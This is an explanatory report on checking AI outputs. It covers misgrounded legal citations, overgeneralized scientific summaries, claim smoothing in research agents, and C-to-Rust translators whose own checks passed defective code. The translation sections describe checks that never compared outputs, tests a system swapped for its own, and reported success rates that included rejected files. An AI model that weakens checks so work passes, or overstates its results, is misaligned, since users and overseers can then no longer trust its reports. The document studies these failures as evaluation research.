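If a page supports a claim, readers who only want to know whether the claim is right don't need to know whether the model used the page. That matters more to publishers who want credit and to anyone trying to find out why a system makes mistakes.

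### Legal research tools

Lawyers have strong reasons to verify citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers then sold research tools that retrieve real cases from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised linked citations free of hallucinations, which can be true in the sense that every cited case exists, even if some don't support the claims they are cited for.

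Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested these tools in 2024 and published the results as *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote just over 200 legal questions, some with false premises, and graded each answer by hand, judging its correctness separately from whether its citations supported it. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a real source that did not support the legal proposition, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

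By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did so on 43%. Retrieval made errors rarer but did not eliminate them. A tool with a low hallucination rate could also be unhelpful, since Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. These figures describe the products as they were in 2024, so they are a poor basis for choosing one to buy today.

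A misgrounded answer is harder to catch than an invented case. A lawyer can expose an invented case in seconds by searching a database, but has to read a real one. Finding the right words in it may not be enough, because the tools sometimes confused a party's argument with the court's ruling, and both appear in the same document. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law. The standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The cited case supports the claim, so a lawyer would need a second source to discover that the claim is false.

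A later comparison had more encouraging results but does not update the Stanford rates. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests models, published a *Legal Research* edition of its *Vals Legal AI Report*. Three specialist tools and ChatGPT had overall scores between 74% and 78%, against 69% for a group of lawyers. The specialist tools did not include products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. The overall score also combines accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer, so it does not measure how often a real citation failed to support its proposition.

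### Systems that return the exact passage

Some systems link a claim to a passage instead of a whole page, which saves the reader from searching the page. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, returns the position of the cited passage in a supplied document, down to the character. The software copies the passage from the document, so the quotation can't be invented.

It does not ensure that the claim follows from the passage, or even that the passage keeps its meaning on its own. Suppose that a newspaper article contains these sentences:

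> Campaigners claimed that the bridge was unsafe. The inspection found no fault.

A system could claim that a bridge was unsafe and quote "the bridge was unsafe" word for word from an article. The quotation seems to support the claim, but the article as a whole does not. A milder form of this problem can occur when a claim is stronger than the quoted evidence.

Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the passages AI-Q extracted had lost necessary context, as had 6.4% of those from MS-Agent. The notes written by AI-Q's researcher model were far worse, with faults in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. They therefore replaced the notes with the extracted passages, so that the orchestrator worked directly from the sources' words.

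Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is not much larger than the uncertainty of about four points on each figure. Even with exact passages to work from, the orchestrator gave too little support for about 30% of the sentences that needed it.

Reddit Answers has a similar weakness. Each of its quotations links to a real comment, but the model writes the text between them, and some of the claims that both verifiers rejected may come from that text. Exact passages are most useful when every claim has one, because the reader can then check each claim against a few lines and reject it if they don't sufficiently support it.

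### Linking every claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose making such links a design requirement for research tools. The tool would keep a record connecting each claim to passages, through any intermediate reasoning, and mark each connection as supporting or contradicting. They define four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims |
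| Provenance soundness | Cited claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim ÷ all such pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

Rasheed and colleagues argue that larger models would not solve the problem, because readers need a path to the evidence to know that even a correct report is correct. They also argue that activity logs are insufficient, because a log records which pages the tool opened but not which sentence supports a given claim. In reply to concerns about the cost of recording these links, they say that structured records have lowered costs in other tasks. That evidence is indirect, and they have not tested the proposal on a working research tool.

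Provenance soundness is close to citation accuracy, so automatic verifiers disagree about it too. A complete record makes a claim easier to check, but the claim still has to be checked.

A report can cite its sources accurately and still omit the other side of a debate. Audits of support miss this problem, which contradiction transparency addresses. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked tools about debated questions and counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked arguments either for or against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, and Copilot's equivalent mode did so for 94.8%. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of the discussions Reddit Answers retrieved but only 0.53% of the comments it selected. As with omissions from a medical note, a reader could check everything in the answer without discovering the missing comments.

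The audits of support also provide little information about audit effort. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes to judge one sentence of a report against everything the model had received. At that pace, checking a report of 100 sentences would take nearly 17 hours. An ordinary reader has an easier task, since the annotators also had to classify the type of error, and a link to the right passage might reduce the time to a minute or less. Rasheed and colleagues' proposal would require developers to run timed tests to find out whether it does.

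## Conclusions stated more strongly than the sources allow

A report that leaves out one side of a debate will usually sound more certain than its sources, even if every citation is accurate. A summary of a single source can also sound more certain than the source does. The invented note on the asthma trial reported that, over eight weeks, adults with mild asthma had fewer night-time attacks on the new inhaler than on the old one. A model might shorten this to "The new inhaler reduces night-time attacks". A reader who checked the note would quickly find support for that sentence and nothing that contradicts it. But the sentence also covers children, severe asthma and years of use, which the trial did not study. Its *scope*, meaning the people and conditions it applies to, is wider than the evidence. A summary can also exaggerate the *strength* of a finding, for instance by writing "proves"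 where the source has "suggests".

### Summaries of single scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models widen conclusions in this way. They collected 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, along with 100 full-length clinical articles. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of them. Two researchers then coded every text, original or summary, for conclusions that were broad in any of three ways. These examples are shortened from the study:

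| Type of broad conclusion | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: covers a whole category instead of the sample | After hip or knee replacement, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
| Present tense | Coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats |
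| Action-guiding: recommends something | The results support a Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease | Doctors should consider the diet as a preferred approach for these patients |

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the others.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The summaries had many more:

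| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These are net figures, calculated by subtracting the 20 broad abstracts from the counts in the table. With the plain request, for example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed three, which gives 45%.

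Telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to thinking of a pink elephant when trying not to, but they tried only one wording and did not test that explanation. Zahraei and colleagues' instruction to report only what the document states helped most models, although it addressed a different fault. Neither instruction mentions how broad a conclusion should be. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make their models report results in the past tense, but they did not test this.

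Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people on the 100 clinical articles because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written by experts for doctors, had summarized the same articles. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the human ones. Odds are not probabilities, so it is wrong to report this as "nearly five times more likely", as many accounts do. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The figure also combines models with very different odds ratios, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek, and leaves out Claude, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not test on full articles. The models might have compared better with press officers, who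 have more reason to exaggerate than the digest's writers do.

### Whether the wider wording misleads anyone

The coding depends on grammar, so it treats harmless and serious changes alike. DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome, and changed little except "was associated" to "is associated". LLaMA 3.3's summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was much more misleading. The trial's conclusion was that two particular doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the time limit, and nothing in the trial's conclusion supported "safe".

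The three types don't cover every serious change. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The coders counted this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause matters much more. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence in each paper warranted one.

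A follow-up study suggests that wording affects how broadly readers interpret a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence findings in generic, past-tense or hedged form, such as "statins reduce the risk", "statins reduced the risk" and "the study suggests that statins reduce the risk". On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, the past-tense version scored about a third of a point lower than the generic one, a modest effect that was weaker among laypeople than among psychologists. Laypeople also interpreted generic findings more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a scientist checking a summary may underestimate how broadly lay readers will interpret it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same questions, rated the findings as broader still.

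Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 test directly on newer models. The closest evidence for current systems comes from research reports, which draw on many sources and are harder to check. A reader can compare a summary with a 250-word abstract in a minute or two if they know to look for lost conditions and changed verbs.

Even then, the abstract may overstate the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly about 14,000 articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was more cautious than the abstract or the conclusion. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a search tool may have access only to the abstract. Its answer can then be faithful to the abstract but miss the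 qualifications in the article.

### Claim smoothing in research reports

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied the same problem in reports built from many documents. They call a claim *smoothed* if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports it, and the conclusion is nevertheless stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their measure, SmoothScore, works in four steps:

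1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges attached to them.
2. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches the full text of every document the report cites for evidence in its favour. A "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups all this evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
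4. A judge model, GPT-5, decides on the smallest repair that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence, and this determines the score.

| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion stands |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or confidence; a reader would otherwise be materially misled |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
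| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge considers how strong a claim is as well as how much evidence there is for and against it. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards answers a program can check, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The support agent found 61 pieces of evidence and the skeptic agent found 77, but the claim still scored 2 because a method can be mainstream while having limits and rivals. If the report had called it the only method that works, a single sound counterexample would have defeated the claim.

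Singha Roy and colleagues gave 125 questions from four existing test sets to seven systems and scored about 5,700 claims. The ranges below cover the four sets. The last column is from the largest set, which has 65 questions about AI research:

| System | Materially overstated (score 3 to 5) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% to 27% | 1% to 3% | 28% |
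| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% to 32% | 2% to 4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% to 54% | 3% to 8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% to 60% | 5% to 9% | 2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59% to 68% | 7% to 13% | under 1% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% to 73% | 12% to 23% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85% to 93% | 22% to 35% | unknown |

The Claude models, which stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 study of summaries, rank in the middle here. The tasks and measures differ too much to show that Claude has become worse, but a model's faithfulness to one abstract is evidently a poor predictor of its faithfulness to twenty papers.

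Luna worked mostly from search excerpts, which had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. In 45 of its 65 reports on AI research, it opened none of the pages it cited. An excerpt may leave out the paragraph that states the limits of a paper's finding. But opening pages does not explain the differences between systems. QUEST opened the most pages and still overstated more than half its claims, perhaps because a second model reads each page for it and passes on only what fits QUEST's stated goal. The figures for how much Claude reads may also be too low, because Anthropic's search tool returns page contents in encrypted form and the researchers could count only full-page retrievals.

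The wording of a question also seems to matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, which encourages the model to choose one. They also found models combining separate results into a conclusion that nobody had tested. One Gemini report was about false satellite signals that mislead self-driving cars. According to its sources, combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser maps often detects such signals, but with some failures and delays. The report's conclusion was that a false signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead".

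### Why checking each citation misses the error

In one question, the user asked which of two ways of building models that handle both text and pictures was more promising. A *token* model turns a picture into a sequence of codes and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. A *diffusion* model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. Luna's report concluded that token modelling "appears more promising than a Stable-Diffusion-centered architecture".

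A checker who examines the citations one at a time would pass the claim. The paper on Emu3, a token model, reports that people preferred its pictures to those of SDXL, a diffusion model. The paper on another model, Show-o, also supports the conclusion in favour of tokens. Both cited pages exist and are on topic.

The skeptic agent found the evidence that this procedure leaves out. In the Emu3 paper's results, the model scored below SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures match their descriptions. Transfusion combines the two approaches, and the results in its paper show that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions. According to the judge, several of the studies found that diffusion or hybrid models scaled better and needed less computing power. The evidence supports calling token modelling viable and fast-improving, but not the better approach. The judge gave the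 claim a 4.

A stricter checker could require a single page to entail the whole conclusion. The Emu3 paper would then fail, because outperforming one rival does not make an approach more promising in general. But the same rule would reject most sound conclusions drawn from several papers, since no single paper states them. Onweller and colleagues' audit has this difficulty with sentences that combine facts from two pages. A checker that tests pages separately will therefore either pass overstated syntheses or reject good ones, depending on how strict it is. To tell them apart, it has to weigh all the relevant evidence together.

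Comparing a claim with every document helps, but it is not enough if each comparison produces a separate verdict. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a measure that tests each claim against each document and reports conflicts between them. Singha Roy and colleagues object that a claim may omit limitations that all the documents share and still count as supported by each one. For example, ten trials in adults could all support "the drug works", and none would contradict it, but a reader would not learn that the drug had not been tested in children.

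The missing context may concern the source rather than its findings. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a review by someone paid to promote it. The review supports the recommendation, but a reader who knew about the payment would give the review less weight.

Checking all the sources together takes a person many hours. The documents behind a typical Luna report on AI research came to about 78,000 words, which would take about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Those behind a Gemini report came to about 255,000 words, or about 17 hours. Software is faster, but *ConflictScore* notes that giving a model all the documents at once, while saving time, often lowers accuracy, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts. A model used as a checker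 can therefore make the same mistake as the system it is checking.

### Supplying the documents and naming the fault

In a further experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues came close to the conditions of the Oxford proposal. They turned off web search, gave Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents their earlier reports had cited, and told them to use no other evidence. In some runs they added instructions to state the conditions of each result, to report disagreements between sources, and to avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. These are the shares of materially overstated claims:

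| | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with the added instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Documents supplied | 23% | 51% |
| Documents supplied with the added instructions | 12% | 25% |

Supplying the documents helped only a little by itself. A model can have all the evidence and still write a conclusion that goes beyond it. The added instructions made a large difference once the model had the full text, perhaps because they describe the fault more precisely than a general request for accuracy does.

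The improvement may look larger than it is, because SmoothScore penalizes claims that are too strong but not claims that are too weak, so it favours vague reports, as the all-or-nothing rule does. Singha Roy and colleagues found that the main conclusions did not necessarily change, and gave matched examples. On one question, Luna originally ranked one training method's results above another's. When supplied with the documents, it wrote that the two studies had measured performance differently, so their scores did not show which method was better. The second answer is better, but the published examples are hand-picked, and nobody measured how many claims had become too vague to use.

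### How far to trust the judge

The scores depend on GPT-5's judgement, so Singha Roy and colleagues compared it with their own. Two of them scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time. But that annotator agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's verdicts that a claim was materially overstated. GPT-5 gave that verdict to between 85% and 93% of Gemini's claims. If a person agreed with 62% of those verdicts too, the share would fall to between 53% and 58%, not counting any overstated claims that GPT-5 had missed.

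The gaps between systems may also be too large. These are the average scores for the 73 claims:

| System | Human annotator | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| DR Tulu | 2.16 | 2.60 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2.71 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 graded Luna, another OpenAI model, more leniently than the annotator did, and the other two systems more harshly. The gap between Luna and Gemini was 0.75 points in the annotator's scores and 1.33 in GPT-5's. With only about 24 claims per system, this could partly be chance. The annotator, GPT-5 and two judge models from Google and Anthropic all ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

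### How much detail a summary can drop

Every summary omits conditions, since a summary that kept them all would be nearly as long as the original. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, defend this kind of compression up to a point. They describe the value of a summary with a formula:

> value = how much of the source the reader can reconstruct × usability ÷ effort of reading

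Shortening a text reduces the effort faster than it reduces what the reader can reconstruct, so the value rises at first. Usability stays close to 1 as long as the text keeps the conditions that make its claims valid. Below a certain length those conditions are lost, and both usability and value collapse because, on this view, a finding without its conditions is a different claim, not just a less detailed one.

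Spitale and Germani's formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and they don't measure any of its terms. The sudden collapse is also doubtful, since SmoothScore's five levels suggest that conclusions can become gradually more misleading. But they are right that the limit depends on the reader. A researcher deciding whether to read a paper needs little more than its topic and the direction of its findings, while someone writing a treatment guideline needs to know who took part and for how long.

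Under the repair test, a missing qualification matters if restoring it would change what the reader concludes. If the sentence is "The new inhaler reduces night-time attacks", restoring "in a trial of 120 people" makes most readers slightly more cautious. Restoring "adults" changes the conclusion for a parent choosing an inhaler for a child, and restoring "over eight weeks" changes it for someone who expects to use one for life. A judge model without information about the reader cannot determine which of these conclusions counts, and two careful people guessing at it may disagree.

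People also disagree about how cautious the wording should be. When Peters and colleagues asked how to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect, 64% of the human respondents chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. Some objected that "suggests" makes a solid result sound doubtful, and many found "might" too vague. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts.

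Spitale and Germani acknowledge, against their own argument, that the alternative to a machine summary is often no summary at all. A doctor who would never have opened the dulaglutide paper might still learn something useful from an overstated sentence about it. They also cite a study in which ten physicians judged the best models' clinical summaries as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Those summaries were for readers who could supply the missing context themselves.

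Summaries that omit a finding's conditions are probably most worrying when people reuse them for another purpose. A researcher may save a one-line summary written for screening papers and paste it into a grant application a year later, when the missing conditions matter. Nobody has yet traced a machine-written summary through this kind of reuse. But scientists were dropping conditions long before language models existed. A 2009 study of the citations around a single medical claim found that researchers had repeated findings without their conditions and presented hypotheses as facts, and that such distortions had reached eight of nine funded grant applications.

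They want tools to link claims to the supporting passages, so that readers can recover what a summary left out, and to report measures much like Rasheed and colleagues' provenance coverage, provenance soundness and audit effort. Such links would help with the asthma sentence, because the missing conditions are in the linked passage. Links would help less with the claim about token models. A reader who followed a link to the human ratings in the Emu3 paper would find real support for the claim and have no reason to open the Transfusion paper.

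## Programs translated from one language to another

Checking a conclusion against everything in its sources can take a person many hours, but when the source is a computer program, a machine can do most of the checking. Companies often want to translate a program from one programming language to another. This task fits the Oxford proposal well, because the new program should do what the old one did and nothing else. A tester can run both programs on the same input and compare the outputs instead of reading the two texts side by side.

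Running both programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs avoids several of the difficulties of checking prose. It is fairly clear what it means for a translated program to match its source, and trying a thousand inputs often takes seconds. The comparison can also reveal omissions, unlike a search of a medical note for unsupported sentences. If the translation leaves out a feature, the two programs will give different outputs when someone uses that feature.

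Much recent research concerns translation from C to Rust. Much of the world's basic software is written in C, which lets a program read or overwrite memory it should leave alone. Attackers exploit the resulting errors. Rust is a newer language whose compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects most code that could cause these errors. But the compiler doesn't compare the Rust program with the C original, so it will accept a translation that is safe but does the wrong thing.

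### What running both programs cannot show

Tests usually cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion inputs to a function that takes one 32-bit whole number. A function that takes two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

No program can take any two programs and always decide correctly whether they are equivalent. If one could, it could also decide whether any program P eventually finishes. It would compare a program that runs P silently and then prints "1" with one that just prints "1", since these two behave alike exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program finishes. Proofs about particular pairs of programs are still possible, and many are easy.

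Translations from C are harder to check because the C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, such as reading past the end of an array or multiplying two signed integers whose product is too large to store. Programmers call this *undefined behaviour*, and a compiler may do anything with such an operation. On an input that triggers it, the original program has no right answer, so a tester who counts a different answer from the Rust program as an error will reject good translations.

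### What the published success rates count

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of such errors. Its dataset has 1,700 code samples in five languages, more than 43,000 translations and 1,748 bugs that the researchers labelled by hand. They also wrote prompts based on the symptoms of the faulty translations, and these prompts improved the models' performance by an average of 5.5%.

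Newer systems combine the model with software that compiles the translation, runs tests and sends failures back for repair. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Rustine. It translated 23 C programs of up to 13,200 lines into Rust that compiled, and the translations passed 87% of about 1.2 million *assertions*, statements in the tests about what a result should be. When a translation failed some assertions, a developer using Rustine's debugging tools needed 4.5 hours on average to complete it.

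The 87% covers only the behaviour the tests exercise. On average, the tests ran 72.2% of the lines in a program, so more than a quarter of the code could have been wrong without affecting the score. Rustine also has the model translate the tests from C to Rust. If the model misreads the same point in both the program and its test, the faulty program can pass.

*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates on a harder task, translating whole projects from C++, a more elaborate descendant of C. Its system passed 91.9% of the tests on seven general projects, against 69.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. On five modules from OpenHarmony, a large existing codebase, the figures were 87.9% and 45.4%. Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the difference comes from the procedure around it, and the Claude Code results don't measure what Claude's own models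 can do.

Req2Rust first has the model list the behaviours that the translation must preserve. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments with medical notes, listing the facts first made the notes much worse. Req2Rust may have had a different result because it later compares the new program with the C++ source as well as with the list, so a mistake in the list can still be corrected. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that this comparison accounted for most of the improvement in behaviour.

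As with summaries, the success rate depends on whether one counts individual tests or whole projects. A project that passes 91.9% of its tests cannot replace the original if users need the features that fail the other 8.1%. If a project counts as a success only when it passes every test, Req2Rust succeeded on four of the seven general projects.

### Re-testing eleven translators

A translation system's success rate depends on the check used to measure it, and developers usually write that check themselves. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 systems that use a language model and report a success rate from an automatic check. In 25 of them, the model revises its Rust code after seeing how the code performs on particular inputs. The revised code may work on those inputs and fail on others, but only six of the 25 report results on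 inputs that the model had not used for repairs. Of the 34 systems, only Heimdall had its check tested on translations known to be wrong.

For eleven systems, the original C programs and their Rust translations had been released in a form that others could run. Hassnain ran each pair on newly generated inputs and compared everything observable, including return values, printed output, error codes and written files. To allow for undefined behaviour, Hassnain counted a difference only if the C program passed automated checks for forbidden operations and gave the same result under several compiler settings. Multiple failures with the same cause counted as one defect.

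All eleven systems had released defective translations. The re-test found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Most of the others appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. These are the six systems with the most translations to test:

| System | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective, but accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs that the re-test caught |
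|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 (16%) | 48 | at least 78% or 60%, depending on the type of function |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 (2%) | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 (24%) | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 (9%) | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 (15%) | 1 | none reported |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 (15%) | 5 | at most 63% |

The systems can't be ranked by these percentages, because each translated different programs. Nearly two thirds of FLOURINE's files are short functions that read or set one field of a record, which are hard to mistranslate. The translations also come from different years, and models from 2024 or earlier produced some of them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model makes mistakes.

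The last column shows how well the re-test detected bugs. Hassnain took translations that agreed with the C, made small deliberate changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and counted how many of these planted bugs the comparison caught. Across all the systems, the share ranged from 20% to 91%, and was lowest for C2SaferRust, which translated standard Unix commands such as `tail`. Many of the planted bugs missed there were in code that none of the 8,574 test cases ran. The nine defects found in C2SaferRust's translations are therefore probably only some of those present.

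The exact total depends on some judgement. A language model helped to group the failures into defects and decide which ones to count. A person who independently judged a sample of twelve agreed with the model on the cause of all nine defects in it, but disagreed twice about whether a case should count. Each counted defect comes with an input that exposes it, so anyone who doubts one can check it by running both programs on that input.

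In total, the systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. The defects could be found by running both programs on the right input, but for 81 of these translations, the released check never compared the programs on such an input. When a check did make a full comparison on an input that exposes a defect, it rejected the translation. For example, ACTOR had rejected every translation in which its recorded inputs expose a defect.

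Tests sometimes missed very simple inputs. Syzygy translated Zopfli, a file compression program, from C to Rust and reported that the translation passed tests on a million random inputs. Those inputs were all at least ten characters long, so the tests missed a difference in how the two programs handle an empty file. The C program writes a short closing block, while the Rust program writes nothing.

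### A model checker that never compared the outputs

VERT used two checks but accepted all 48 of its defective translations. One check was a *fuzzer*, which generates large numbers of inputs automatically. But as released, VERT's command only replayed saved inputs, and only two of its 506 test programs came with any. The other check was Kani, a *model checker*. A model checker checks whether any input within set limits makes an assertion false, without trying the inputs one by one. Here the assertion was that the two programs give the same output.

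One of the translated programs calculates hexagonal numbers, which count the dots in a pattern of nested hexagons. The C program computes n(2n − 1). The Rust program adds the first n terms of 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, which gives n². It should have added 1 + 5 + 9 and so on.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, n(2n − 1) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 276 |
| Rust, n² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

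The formulas differ by n(n − 1), which is zero only when n is 0 or 1, so the translation is wrong for every larger number.

VERT's test code ran the Rust program with n fixed at 12. It then ran a mechanically produced copy of the C program, letting the model checker choose n only from 0 and 1. Hassnain found that the checker could therefore never reach the assertion. Presumably the test code compares outputs only when both programs have received the same input. A model checker reports success when it finds no violation, so it also reports success when it never reaches the assertion. VERT's records contain 90 successes of this kind.

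Giving both programs the same n would not have been enough to fix this check. With n limited to 0 and 1, the model checker would have compared the programs only on the two inputs where they agree, and passed the translation again. Raising the limit to 2 would have exposed the error, as would running the C program with n = 12.

The same program shows how undefined behaviour limits a comparison. Its result is a signed 32-bit number, so it can't exceed 2,147,483,647. For n = 32,768 the C program's answer is 2,147,450,880, which fits. For n = 32,769 the answer is too large, so the C has no defined result and a tester can't count any Rust output as a translation error. The programs also differ for negative numbers, such as n = −5, where the C gives 55 and the Rust gives 0, but no one would need a hexagonal number for a negative n. Hassnain tested VERT's whole-number functions only between 0 and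 512 and did not count six further functions that go wrong only outside that range.

Hassnain also ran VERT's fuzzer properly, for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective functions. It reported failures in 24, but only six of the reports identified real differences on inputs for which the C code has a right answer. The other 18 functions were also defective, but a developer who investigated the reported input would have found nothing wrong with the translation there and might have dismissed the warning.

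### Checks that compared only part of the output

A test with the right input still misses an error if it doesn't check the part of the output that is wrong. The Unix command `tail` prints the end of a file, and `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, which in plain English text are the last three characters. C2SaferRust's version prints the last three lines instead. The new code reads the `-c` option correctly but stores it in a new variable, while the rest of the program still uses an old one that never changes.

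C2SaferRust's log records that this rewrite passed its tests. When Hassnain ran the tests again, the released translation failed two of 27, one because of this defect. So the tests could catch the error, but the log did not reliably record what the released program does.

C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, passed its acceptance test for a different reason. It can lose the last part of its input, including 4,095 bytes of the file used in that test. But the test was meant to check whether the program reports a full disk, so it sent the output to a device that always behaves like a full disk and compared only the error message and exit status.

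In a poker program translated by SACTOR, one function returns "true" for every card. The program's test prints a failure message but exits with the code for success, and SACTOR checks only the exit code. RustMap's version of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, so the ordinary decompressor rejects the files. RustMap's check first ran each file through a tool for recovering damaged archives, which removed the fault before the comparison.

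Another system, His2Trans, translated a small library for handling text. One function should append a given number of characters from a string, but the Rust version ignores the number and appends the whole string. When called to append one character of "hello", it appends all five. The library came with a test that catches this error, but His2Trans had replaced the library's tests with 14 of its own, none of which calls the function.

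FLOURINE's check, by contrast, rejected all six of the defective files that Hassnain found, but the developers released them as successes. For each of 20 programs, the published collection contains the model's first attempt instead of the version that the check had accepted. One of the six files should pack four small numbers into a single large one. Given 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C version returns 775,475,992, while the Rust version adds them and returns 337. A user who relied on FLOURINE's reported success rate would have had no reason to suspect that the collection included files the check had rejected.

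### When the original program is wrong

Testing a translation against the original program makes the original's mistakes part of the standard. In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C. In one of His2Trans's functions, the Rust is correct and the supplied C is not. Hassnain counted this as a defect because the task was to preserve the C's behaviour. A machine can detect this conflict between faithfulness and correctness, but only someone who knows what the program is for can decide whether to keep the old mistake, which other software may have come to depend on.

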